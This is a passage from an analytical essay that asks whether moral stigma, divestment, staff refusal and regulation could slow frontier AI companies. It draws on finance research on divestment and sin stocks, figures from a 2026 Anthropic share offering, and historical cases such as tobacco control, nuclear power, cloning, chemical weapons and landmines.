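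They tested the prediction on companies that joined or left the ethical index between 2002 and 2021. Joining raised a company's share price by 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance. Since a share price reflects many years of profits, the effect on the annual cost of capital would be even smaller.

### South Africa, tobacco and oil

Advocates of divestment most often cite the campaign against apartheid. From the 1970s, American universities, churches and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found almost no effect on the value of those companies or of banks that lent there, or on South Africa's own markets. Part of the reason, as Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) note in *The price of sin*, is that the companies did little of their business in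 South Africa. Teoh and colleagues also suggested, in a passage quoted by the Nairobi Law Monthly, that the boycott mainly moved shares and operations from "socially responsible" owners to more indifferent ones.

Welch later told students in Los Angeles that even the American sanctions of 1986, which restricted trade and bank lending, had no measurable effect on the Johannesburg stock exchange. A campaigner in the audience replied that divestment is a political tool, not an economic one, according to the Daily Bruin (2014). That is fair, because a campaign that never moved a share price could still have helped bring about the sanctions. But advocates of divestment cannot cite South Africa as a case where it deprived companies of money.

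Lenders did more immediate damage than shareholders. In 1985 Chase Manhattan, an American bank, stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks followed, and within weeks the government froze repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. A company doesn't need new money when its shareholders sell, but a borrower needs it at once when a loan falls due. But the banks also feared losing their money in a country under a state of emergency, so moral pressure was at most part of the reason they stopped lending.

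The best evidence that stigma can lower share prices comes from "sin stocks". Hong and Kacperczyk compared 193 American tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies with similar companies in businesses such as food, soft drinks and hotels. Between 1980 and 2006, institutions held about 23% of the shares of sin companies, against 28% for the others. Investors most open to public pressure, such as pension funds, universities and banks, stayed away, but mutual funds and hedge funds did not.

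Sin companies were also 15–20% cheaper than similar companies. From 1965 to 2006, their shares returned about 0.26 percentage points a month more than those of comparable companies, or roughly 3% a year. The difference was 2.5% a year without tobacco, and about the same in Canada and seven large European markets, although the result there is statistically weaker.

A 15–20% discount would lower the $50 share to between $40 and $42.50, while Berk and van Binsbergen's main estimate lowers it to $49.98. The number of investors who refuse to hold the shares cannot explain the gap. Ethical screens covered about 12% of professionally managed money in 2001, but sin companies were a very small part of the market (only 56 companies in 2006), and the formula predicts a smaller effect when *V* is smaller. Either the formula leaves something out or most of the discount has other causes.

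Hong and Kacperczyk suggest that one such cause is buyers wanting compensation for the risk of lawsuits, which stigma increases. They also acknowledge that tobacco and gambling companies may have had unexpectedly good news, which would raise their returns without any stigma. Luo and Balvers (2015), in *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, argue instead that the extra return is a "boycott risk premium", which lawsuits, neglect by investors and difficulty in trading the shares cannot readily explain. They find that this premium also affects companies that nobody is boycotting. Because these explanations differ, the cause of the discount is less well established than its size.

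Even if stigma caused all of the extra return on their shares, the industries survived. Their companies borrowed more than similar companies in other industries, which Hong and Kacperczyk expected because lending is less visible to the public than share ownership. The extra return went to investors willing to own the shares, much as the higher pay in a stigmatised industry goes to workers who feel no shame.

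Campaigners against fossil fuels had a subtler theory. In *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) accepted that universities and public pension funds own too little of the oil industry for their sales to push share prices down for long. They thought stigma was the greater threat. A company with a bad name may lose customers, suppliers and staff, and laws restricting the industry had followed divestment in almost every earlier campaign the paper reviewed. Investors who expect such things also expect lower profits, so they will pay less for the shares. Buyers with no moral objection to the company would not cancel out that fall, because they would expect lower profits too.

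This theory is hard to test, since the public anger that produced the divestment may also produce new laws. Later research has looked at how much new capital companies raise instead of at their share prices. In *Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?*, Cojoianu, Ascui, Clark and colleagues (2021) compared 33 countries between 2000 and 2015. Domestic oil and gas companies raised less capital in countries where investors had pledged more divestment. But banks in countries with strong divestment commitments and strict environmental rules lent more to oil and gas companies abroad. So campaigners seem able to reduce funding in one country, although some of it moves to another.

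### Selling or voting

In *Exit vs. Voice* (2021), the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare how well Hirschman's exit and voice work for investors. In their model, each company does harm worth *h* to the world unless it pays a cost *d* to become clean. Society gains from the change if *h* is greater than *d*. Investors weigh other people's welfare at a fraction *λ* of their own, and *λ* is zero for a purely selfish investor.

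Suppose the shareholders can vote on whether the company should become clean. Someone who owns a millionth of it loses only a millionth of *d* if it does, so her vote depends almost entirely on the effect on everybody else, *h* − *d*, multiplied by her *λ*. If she cares about others even slightly, she votes for the change whenever society would gain from it. A majority of such shareholders is therefore enough to get the best outcome. If most shareholders have a *λ* of exactly zero, voting achieves nothing.

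Divestment can do some good in that second case, because it lowers the value of dirty companies and gives even greedy managers a reason to change. But selfish investors buy much of what the others sell, so the share of companies that change is smaller than the share of investors who divest. Divestment also requires a higher *λ*, since nobody in the model divests unless at least one investor has a *λ* above three-quarters of *d*/*h*.

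The paper's example is DuPont, a chemical company that chose in 1984 not to spend $350 million on filters that would have prevented $1.1 billion of harm from a toxic chemical. An investor would be willing to help pay for a $1 million shareholder vote on the filters if her *λ* were above 1/750, or about 0.0013, provided that most of the other shareholders cared a little too. With the same figures for harm and cost, divestment could not begin unless somebody's *λ* were above 0.24, which means caring about strangers roughly a quarter as much as about oneself.

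Broccardo and colleagues also found that divestment can push companies into a change that costs more than the harm it prevents, because an investor who sells her shares has no reason to consider the cost to other shareholders. Divestment might also do harm by making capital more expensive. An AI company short of money could release models earlier to bring in revenue sooner, or cut safety research that earns nothing.

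Broccardo and colleagues say the model's biggest limitation is that it takes people's values as fixed. They argue that exit is better than voice at changing minds, because the press can report each famous person or institution that joins, while a shareholder vote is news twice at most. They cite evidence that boycotts succeed mostly by damaging companies' reputations in the media, not by reducing sales. A motivated minority might therefore achieve more by leaving than by voting, whether or not its cause is good. This is close to Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury's theory, and it is the best argument for expecting public refusals of AI jobs to have a larger effect than the vacancies alone would.

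*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) examined 2,152 engagements in which a large institutional investor tried to change the conduct of 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009, on matters from climate policy to the running of the board. About 18% succeeded. In the year after a successful attempt, the company's shares did about 7% better than expected, while after a failure they did no better or worse. The successful requests were probably ones that managers could grant without losing money. Delaying its next model for a year would cost an AI company much more.

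Berk and van Binsbergen also prefer engagement to selling, because buying shares gives investors votes. They think investors can also fund worthwhile but loss-making projects that nobody else will pay for. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which came with a board seat, resembled both approaches.

### Why staff are not like shareholders

These findings only partly carry over to employees, because researchers' work is less interchangeable than investors' money. When a shareholder sells, the company has as much money as before, whereas a researcher who resigns takes her labour and some of her knowledge with her. Broccardo and colleagues therefore expect a boycott by workers, especially highly qualified ones, to do more than a boycott by customers, and a boycott by customers to do more than divestment. They add that if a company dominates the market for a certain kind of worker, a large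 enough group of refusers can force it to change without being worse off themselves. No AI company dominates the market for researchers in that way, since its researchers can go to a rival.

Voice differs even more, because shareholders can vote managers out, while most employees can only argue, at the risk of their jobs. A shareholder who owns a tiny part of many companies loses almost nothing if one of them becomes cautious. An Anthropic engineer with most of her savings in its stock could lose a great deal, so she would need a far higher *λ* to want her company to become cautious. Her colleagues may also change her mind, which is much less likely for someone who owns the company through a pension fund. But she may know things about the models that no outside shareholder does.

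The model also assumes that everybody knows *h*, the harm a company does. This assumption fails for investors and employees alike, because people's estimates of the danger from AI differ by many orders of magnitude. A kind shareholder who thinks the danger is imaginary will vote for faster development. Campaigners would need to change her estimate of the risk rather than shame her for greed, which is not her motive.

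### The money behind the AI companies in late 2026

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was a severe test of whether investors already feel any stigma. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups was suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they had knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophe. Two months before the offering, Anthropic's own chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. The company still sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. They closed 17% higher on the first day, although American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

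The sale raised $81.3 billion, with about $79.4 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were to buy another $26 billion of shares privately, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The price might have been higher without the lawsuit and the warnings, but there were plenty of buyers.

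If a much stronger stigma had led investors to value Anthropic 15–20% lower, as the sin-stock research found for tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies, the same shares would have raised $12–16 billion less. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, including about $70 billion due within a year, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The lost money would have covered two to three months of that year's spending. Losing it could slow the company somewhat if it couldn't borrow the difference or earn it from customers, who paid it about $17 billion in the third quarter.

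Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives a much smaller effect. Suppose AI companies made up 10% of the market and their shares had a correlation of only 0.5 with the rest. If people with 5% of all investors' money refused to hold them, the companies' cost of capital would rise by 2.4 basis points, and the $50 share would lose 12 cents. Effective altruists control far less than 5% of investors' money, and some of the movement's largest donors would be selling the stock that funds their giving.

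Now that Anthropic has raised its money, further trading in its shares will affect it mainly in two ways. It has about $825 billion of computing commitments that fall due after the first year, so it may need to sell more shares, and how many will depend on the market price. It also pays staff partly in stock, so a long fall in the price would make its job offers less attractive. Campaigners would find it hard to cause such a fall, but worries about profits can do so quickly. In the week after the listing, the shares fell more than 14% from their first closing price, far more than Berk and van Binsbergen would expect from any plausible divestment campaign. Stigma could lower the price in the same way if it made investors worry about new laws or lost customers.

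Small investors may be easier to shame than hedge funds, but they matter little here. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for them, or about $16 billion of shares at most. If half of them had refused on principle, other buyers would probably have taken the shares at or near the same price. Although pension funds and universities would also be selling to other investors, they are better targets because they have to answer to members and students, and because the public can check whether they have kept a promise to sell.

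Shareholders who would rather stay and vote can be outvoted by founders with extra votes. Broccardo and colleagues predicted that founders who expect pressure from ethical investors may give themselves such votes, and the founders of several AI companies or their parents hold them, though not necessarily for that reason. Anthropic's founders have a narrow majority, Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Google's parent, Alphabet. At these companies, voice can win only if a few founders care about the harm and agree with the campaigners about how large it is. It is no longer enough that most investors care. The extra votes also protect the founders from shareholders who want more speed. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", and outside shareholders have little power to make him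 do so as long as the founders stay united.

Divestment is least likely to work on AI developers with rich parent companies. Alphabet pays for Google DeepMind largely out of its advertising profits, and Meta funds its AI work in the same way, so neither has to persuade new shareholders to fund that work. Miller hoped that falling share prices would make parent companies like these sell or close their AI units. But investors who avoid Alphabet have to give up one of the largest holdings in almost every index fund, and its share price would have to fall very far before closing the unit looked better than keeping it. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion from a share offering in June, according to Moran. Stigma is also unlikely to stop Google, Microsoft and Nvidia from investing in Anthropic, since they build or sell AI themselves.

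Campaigners have a better chance of influencing a company when it raises money privately, because it needs new money and there are fewer possible buyers. A review that Broccardo and colleagues cite found that divestment had almost no lasting effect on publicly traded shares, but that exit from other kinds of investment can affect valuations and the cost of capital. Loans for data centres may be one of these kinds, since the borrower has to find a willing lender for each new project, though lenders can also act with less publicity. But Anthropic had not lacked buyers. Its last private round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

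An investor's refusal matters most when a company is new and has few willing backers. Jaan Tallinn, who led an early funding round for Anthropic, might have listened to others who shared his worries about AI. If effective altruists had already regarded such investments as shameful, Anthropic might have started later or smaller. Its founders might also have stayed at OpenAI or raised the money from people who cared less about safety. Stigma within effective altruism could probably still deprive only similar young companies of money, and those are not the companies that campaigners most want to slow down.

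## How stigma becomes law

Much depends on Miller's claim that law follows stigma, because a law could bind even those AI companies that can replace lost recruits and investors. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* mentions chemical weapons and human cloning as examples, and cannabis as a reverse case, because American states legalised it after the stigma had faded. The link is loose in the case of cannabis, since polls have shown a majority of Americans in favour of legalisation since about 2013, but the federal ban was still in place more than a decade later.

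A case supports Miller's argument only if condemnation came before the law and helped bring it about. The order alone proves little, since evidence of harm can cause both the condemnation and the law. A law can also come first and create the stigma, because people often look down on what the state forbids.

### Fifty years of tobacco control

In 1950 British and American researchers published studies that strongly linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies disputed the evidence in newspaper advertisements in 1954 and promised more research. In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio from 1971. These first laws followed medical evidence, at a time when about two in five American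 adults smoked and smoking carried little stigma.

Smoke-free rules depended on the harm smoking did to people other than smokers. As long as smoking seemed to hurt only smokers, tobacco companies could say that they had chosen the risk. Minnesota restricted smoking in many public places in 1975, and during the 1980s researchers linked other people's smoke to lung cancer. Congress then banned smoking on short domestic flights and, in 1990, on almost all domestic flights. In 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all workplaces, including bars. Bar staff had never agreed to breathe the smoke, and critics of AI companies similarly complain that the companies are gambling with other people's lives.

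Organised attacks on the tobacco companies came late. In 1988 Californians voted to raise the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack, and the state spent some of the money on advertisements that portrayed tobacco executives as cynical. In 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Leaked documents soon showed that one of these companies had privately called it addictive thirty years earlier.

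The leaks also changed the lawsuits. Smokers had been suing since 1954 but had collected almost nothing, because juries tended to blame them for smoking. The new plaintiffs were states, which could not be blamed in that way and wanted to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states for at least $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on their advertising. They immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack, which passed much of the cost on to smokers.

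Denormalisation is the public-health term for making a product and its makers socially unacceptable. *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* dates its entry into tobacco control to the late 1990s. By then the United States already had packet warnings, advertising limits and many smoke-free rules.

| Year | American adults who smoked | Main developments since the previous row |
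|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% | Surgeon General's report |
| 1980 | 33.2% | Packet warnings, end of broadcast advertising, first state smoke-free laws |
| 1990 | 25.5% | Evidence on passive smoking, smoke-free flights |
| 2000 | 23.3% | Attacks on the industry, state lawsuits, the settlement |
| 2010 | 19.3% | National anti-industry advertising, higher taxes, smoke-free bars |
| 2020 | 12.5% | E-cigarettes, further taxes, a minimum age of 21 |

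Smoking fell by 17 percentage points before 1990, before most of the attacks on the industry, and by only two points in the 1990s, when the attacks peaked. The attacks were clearly not necessary for a large decline. They may still have worked, because addicted adults are slow to quit and a campaign that reaches teenagers takes years to affect the adult smoking rate.

### What the attacks on the industry added

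The best measurements concern teenagers. Florida had settled separately with the tobacco companies, and in 1998 it used some of the money to stigmatise them through "truth", a campaign that told teenagers the companies were manipulating them. A foundation set up under the 46-state settlement took the campaign nationwide in 2000.

Matthew Farrelly and colleagues evaluated the national campaign and attributed about 22% of the decline in teenage smoking up to 2002 to it. The share of school students who smoked fell from about 25% to 18% between 1999 and 2002, so the campaign's contribution would be about 1.6 percentage points. Teenagers with more exposure to the advertisements smoked less, although the extra benefit shrank at high levels of exposure.

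By the end of 2010 researchers had published 60 papers on campaigns or beliefs that cast the tobacco industry as the villain. Most of those that measured smoking found less of it where such campaigns or beliefs were stronger, but the evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests. The studies relied on self-reported smoking. About two-thirds were cross-sectional, so teenagers who already disliked smoking may simply have remembered the advertisements better. The foundation that ran the national campaign paid for 12 of the evaluations. Three randomised trials found that advertisements about industry manipulation did not make teenagers less inclined to smoke. The effect also seems to fade after a campaign ends, since youth smoking in Florida had risen by 6.8% four years after the state ended its campaign.

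These studies measured smoking and attitudes, but Miller's claim is about legislation, for which the evidence is mostly historical. Jarman (2019) credits activists who portrayed tobacco as a deadly industry with winning many national rules and the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005. She also writes that stigma was little help to governments when tobacco companies, after losing in the high courts of Australia and Uruguay over packaging rules, challenged the same rules under trade and investment agreements. Those agreements treat tobacco like any other product, so the governments had to show that they had made their rules properly.

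A rough calculation suggests that higher prices explain at most about half of the fall in American smoking between 1965 and 2020. In rich countries, a 10% rise in price typically cuts cigarette sales by about 4%. The average American price roughly tripled over that period after inflation, which at that rate would multiply sales by 3^−0.4, or about 0.64. If the number of smokers fell in the same proportion, price alone would have reduced smoking from 42% to about 27% of adults. It actually fell to 12.5%, a drop about twice as large. The estimate for price is probably too high, because some smokers respond to a higher price by cutting down without quitting. The rest of the decline has to come from knowledge of the danger, smoke-free rules, treatment, e-cigarettes and stigma, and this calculation can't separate their effects.

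Smoking bans created some of the stigma by sending smokers out to the pavement, where everyone can see that they are the exception. *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* notes that researchers often see norms as the link between policy and behaviour, with laws changing what people regard as normal and so how much they smoke. The shame also spread beyond the tobacco companies. In Scotland, where adult smoking fell from 28% in 2003 to 21% in 2016, people who were already poor and marginalised bore most of it, according to *E‐cigarettes, vaping and performativity in the context of tobacco denormalisation*.

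All this took decades. The share of American adults who smoke took about forty years to halve after the Surgeon General's report. Worldwide, cigarettes started to become less profitable only in 2008, and companies sold 20% fewer of them over the next ten years, according to *Identifying misleading corporate narratives*. The industry still makes a lot of money. In 2023, Altria, which sells Marlboro in the United States, made an operating profit of roughly 60% on its cigarette and cigar revenue after excise taxes.

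The rules also spread unevenly. By 2014 the least developed countries had passed only 45% of the policies that the tobacco treaty recommends, compared with 70% in rich countries. *The vector of the tobacco epidemic* (Lee, Ling and Glantz, 2012) reviews research on how tobacco companies promoted smoking and obstructed controls in low- and middle-income countries. A company with a bad reputation in California can still find customers and friendly ministers elsewhere.

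### Nuclear power

Nuclear power lost its prestige faster. According to American Affairs, faith in it lasted through the 1950s and 1960s. Disney broadcast "Our Friend the Atom" in 1957, and General Electric taught children about fission at the 1964 World's Fair. That same year, local protests ended plans for a reactor at Bodega Bay in California. Campaigns like that one grew into national organisations.

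*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes what happened next. It is one of several case studies by the research group AI Impacts on valuable technologies that people gave up because of possible harm to others. Regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes when a plant was already half built, although the American campaigners never defeated nuclear power in national politics. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. The United States has completed only two reactors begun since 1978, both in Georgia.

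It is hard to say how much of this was due to stigma. AI Impacts doesn't know whether activists deliberately drove up costs or regulators had no reason to keep them down. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities were cancelling reactor orders years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. All of this could happen without the public thinking nuclear engineers were evil, as long as people were frightened enough that no regulator wanted to approve something that might go wrong.

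AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes that incentive. Regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes badly, but nobody blames them for the benefits lost when they reject a plant. Fear can therefore affect decisions long after protests end. Rules that prevent construction also stop engineers from learning to build more cheaply, which keeps the technology unattractive. Until about 1970, nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them.

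Italy and Germany made the choice more openly. After the Chernobyl disaster, between 70% and 80% of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided to phase out its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last of them in 2023. France, by contrast, adopted its nuclear programme without a public or parliamentary debate and got 70% of its electricity from reactors despite large protests. The outcome therefore depended both on stigma and on whether opponents could act through a vote, a court or a regulator.

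Giving up nuclear power was expensive. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors cost $1.6 billion a year in operating expenses and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. For the United States, it estimates that moving a fifth of electricity generation from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion and 20,000 lives a year. The $16 billion figure rests on the uncertain assumption that nuclear power under better rules would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, but the estimate of lives saved depends on it much less. Voters and officials will evidently give up large benefits out of fear, even when the technology they fear is safer than the one they continue to use.

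But much of that benefit would have gone to people breathing cleaner air, and no company could charge them for it. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases it studied show people resisting a strong temptation. AI companies can charge for most of what they offer. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* added that a developer can train an AI system, release it within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians will have more reason to protect AI than they had to protect reactors.

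Opposition to nuclear power has also weakened since technology companies began seeking electricity for AI data centres. Carnegie, a think tank, reports that American support has risen for a decade, that over half of the public now favours more nuclear power, and that these companies are a main force behind the revival. According to the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the rush to power AI has led to efforts to speed up nuclear projects that raise serious safety and oversight concerns. If demand for AI can loosen rules on reactors after half a century, rules on AI itself would face at least as much pressure.

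### Cloning and edited embryos

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Most people who heard the news were appalled by the idea of cloning humans, and religious leaders, politicians and many scientists condemned it. Within two weeks President Clinton had barred federal money for human cloning. By the following January, European countries were signing a treaty against it. In this case condemnation came before the restrictions, as Miller says, and both came before anyone had been harmed.

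The ban was less complete than he suggests. Congress never passed a federal law against reproductive cloning, because its members could not agree on whether to forbid cloning embryos for research too. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005. Countries also gave up very little by restricting cloning. Dolly was the one success in 277 attempts, and infertile couples could turn to IVF or donors. No cloning company had billions in revenue to defend, so the case is weak evidence of what stigma can do against an industry that does.

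In 1997 a European convention banned genetic changes that a person's descendants would inherit, about fifteen years before scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool that made editing embryos practical. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had used CRISPR to edit the embryos of twin girls. Scientists around the world denounced him within days, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The scandal also led China to adopt a stricter law that made the practice a specific crime.

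Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, finds this case encouraging because countries that might gain an edge from genetically altering their children have mostly refrained, without an explicit agreement among them all. Her explanation is that similar worries can lead to similar rules in many places. It also helped that parents at risk of passing on a disease can usually screen embryos instead of editing them. The restraint may not last, since American start-ups have begun raising money for embryo-editing research.

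### Poison gas and landmines

Miller's account of chemical weapons leaves out most of the history. European powers disapproved of poison gas enough to promise in 1899 not to fire shells that spread it, but the promise did not prevent gas warfare. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, which the 1899 wording arguably did not cover, and both sides then used gas for the rest of the war.

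After the First World War, soldiers, the Red Cross and the public condemned poison gas, and in 1925 governments agreed not to use it. Many reserved the right to retaliate with it and kept stockpiles. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it on Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. A ban on making and keeping such weapons, with inspections, took effect only in 1997, 82 years after the gas attack at Ypres. By then armies had little to lose from a ban, because masks protect trained troops and other weapons can do most of what gas does.

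The stigma against poison gas attached more to the weapon than to its makers. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led Germany's gas programme, received a Nobel Prize in 1919 for his earlier work on ammonia. Scientists in some Allied countries shunned him for a time, but the treaties against gas did not depend on ruining the chemists who developed it.

The campaign against landmines is the best example for campaigners who want stigma to become law quickly. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and 122 governments signed a treaty at the end of 1997. The victims, many of them children, could be photographed easily, and the campaign's demand was simple. The campaign also named companies involved in making mines, and some of them, including Motorola, promised to stop supplying parts. Condemnation clearly preceded the treaty and almost certainly helped to bring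 it about.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines on their borders. The victims of mines were as visible as before, but these countries now had more use for the weapon.

Grace uses a small game to ask when rivals would hold back from a dangerous technology. Two countries choose whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a country that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If anybody builds, there is also a probability *p* that everything is destroyed, which costs each country 10. In her example *p* is 50%, and each country then does best by copying the other. Working through the same payoffs for other values of *p* gives two thresholds:

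- A country gains by building alone if 9 − 20*p* is above zero, so if *p* is below 45%.
- A country gains by building when its rival does if −10*p* − 1 is above −10, so if *p* is below 90%.

Now suppose that building also brings disgrace worth another 5 units. The thresholds fall to 20% and 40%. At a risk of 30%, two countries that both feel the disgrace can agree to hold back, though both would build without it. If only one feels it, the other still builds, and the first does better by building too. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how stigma can partly make up for disagreement about the risk if leaders in both countries feel it.

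### Rules that needed little stigma

The limits on CFCs count against Miller's view that strong rules require moral disgust. In 1974 chemists warned that these gases, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production, although few people thought refrigerator engineers were wicked. Evidence of the danger mattered, and the prospect of substitutes made the largest manufacturer willing to accept limits. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs as a plausible case of restraint that the group has yet to investigate.

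The other example comes from Grace's list of technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. Biologists who were learning to combine DNA from different species paused some of their own experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference the next year. Supporters of inside engagement hope AI researchers will restrain their own work in the same way. But the biologists acted before large companies depended on the results, and their pause was short.

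Most of Grace's other entries also show caution more than shame. By her account, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people think. She acknowledges that her list is a set of guesses about which technologies would have been valuable. It is good evidence that people often hold technologies back, but campaigners can't use it to judge how much stigma contributes.

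### Fields that scientists avoid

Stigma can restrain research without any law. Since the 1970s, scientists have proposed cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that this kind of geoengineering could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet climate scientists hardly studied it for about thirty years because it was taboo. The taboo ended in 2006 when one respected person, the editor of a major climate journal, broke it, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

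AI Impacts doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering could now form around AI. That taboo worked while the field was small and hardly anyone's career depended on it. AI already has a huge body of research, and many people have spent their careers on it.

Miller's examples are behaviour genetics, his own field of evolutionary psychology, and research on intelligence and sex differences. He believes that stigma has greatly slowed them by keeping away students, grants and journals. It probably has discouraged work on some questions, but behaviour genetics has still grown enormously. A leading study of genes and education covered about 127,000 people in 2013, and its successor in 2022 covered about 3 million. Cheap DNA testing seems to have helped the field more than stigma hurt it. Grace agrees that stigma slows research on intelligence, but she is unsure what economic value anyone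 lost as a result. Few companies would pay for answers to the questions under taboo, so these examples are weak evidence about whether stigma could slow AI, which companies are eager to sell.

### Industries that live with stigma

Pornography has been disreputable but mostly legal for decades. The stigma has affected the industry's suppliers more than its customers. In December 2020 a newspaper column described videos of child abuse on Pornhub, one of the largest sites. Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments there, and within days the site had removed millions of videos from unverified users. Miller expects banks and cloud companies to do something similar to AI. But Pornhub accounted for a tiny share of Visa's business, whereas the companies that sell chips and computing to AI developers owe much of their growth to those developers.

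Laws passed in response to public anger tend to address the specific thing people were angry about. For pornography, the laws dealt with children's access. Many American states now require pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and the Supreme Court upheld the Texas version in 2025, but adults can still watch what they like. Tobacco laws similarly protect bystanders and teenagers while leaving cigarettes on sale.

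A backlash against AI may not produce laws that stop the development of superintelligence. One critic of *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* predicted that it would not lead to rules that were drastic, well aimed and international enough to matter, because people would be reacting to misuse of narrow AI, and most of the danger lies elsewhere. Outrage over chatbots and teenagers, for example, could lead to age checks on chatbots and leave companies free to train larger models. To get a broader law, campaigners would need to write it in advance and persuade legislators to pass it while people were still angry.

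Cybercrime is illegal and despised, yet in 2023 victims paid more than $1 billion in ransoms to hackers who had locked or stolen their data. Some gangs operate from Russia, where the authorities mostly leave them alone if they attack foreigners. One tolerant government is enough to keep such a trade going. Frontier AI would be harder to hide, because it needs large data centres and chips that few companies can make. If those requirements shrink, it will become easier to hide, as cybercrime is.

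### Which conditions favour restraint

The table scores each case on five conditions. A 2 means the condition made restraint easier, a 1 that it was mixed, and a 0 that it made restraint harder. "Low economic value" refers to how much producers and users stood to lose. The last column gives the time from the first major alarm or campaign to the main rule or, for tobacco, to the halving of American smoking. The scores are rough judgements made with knowledge of how each case ended.

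Adding up the scores would be misleading, because tobacco scores 7 and cloning 6, yet governments moved against cloning at once and still permit cigarettes. Economic value seems to explain more than the other conditions, since none of the cases with a 0 in that column ended in an effective ban. Visible victims are neither necessary for a ban, as cloning and CFCs show, nor sufficient, as the case of ransom gangs shows.

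Frontier AI has a few large producers, which makes it easier to regulate than pornography. Inspectors could find its data centres, although AI Impacts points out that training a dangerous model may look much like updating a search engine. Narrow AI could replace frontier AI for some uses but not all. Some users have already come to harm, but the catastrophe that campaigners fear most is hypothetical. Companies can profit from the technology's enormous economic value. In these respects AI looks more like tobacco than cloning, and the tobacco campaign took decades to achieve partial success.

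Even a partial success on that scale might not be enough. AI Impacts notes that someone worried about nuclear waste will think two power plants about twice as bad as one, so preventing even one is a gain. But if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a rule that stopped nine out of ten developers would leave much of the danger, though it could buy time for safety research.

| Case | Identifiable victims | Substitutes | Low economic value | Few producers | Easy to detect | Years to effect |
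|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | About 40, and still legal |
| Nuclear power (US) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | About 15, now weakening |
| Human cloning | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Less than 1 for the first bans |
| Embryo editing | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | European ban preceded the technique |
| Chemical weapons | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 for use, 82 for possession |
| Landmines | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5, without the largest powers |
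| CFCs | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Pornography | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Still mostly legal |
| Cybercrime | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Illegal but thriving |
| Frontier AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Unknown |

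## What employees have changed at AI companies

Laws against tobacco, reactors and weapons mostly took years to pass, but a company can change course within days if its staff demand it. AI workers have demanded changes several times since 2018, and their employers have often given way. Proving that staff pressure was the reason is harder, because managers were usually also dealing with an accident, bad press or the prospect of regulation. Most of the concessions were also policies or promises, which do not necessarily delay more capable models.

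### Earlier cases at Google and OpenAI

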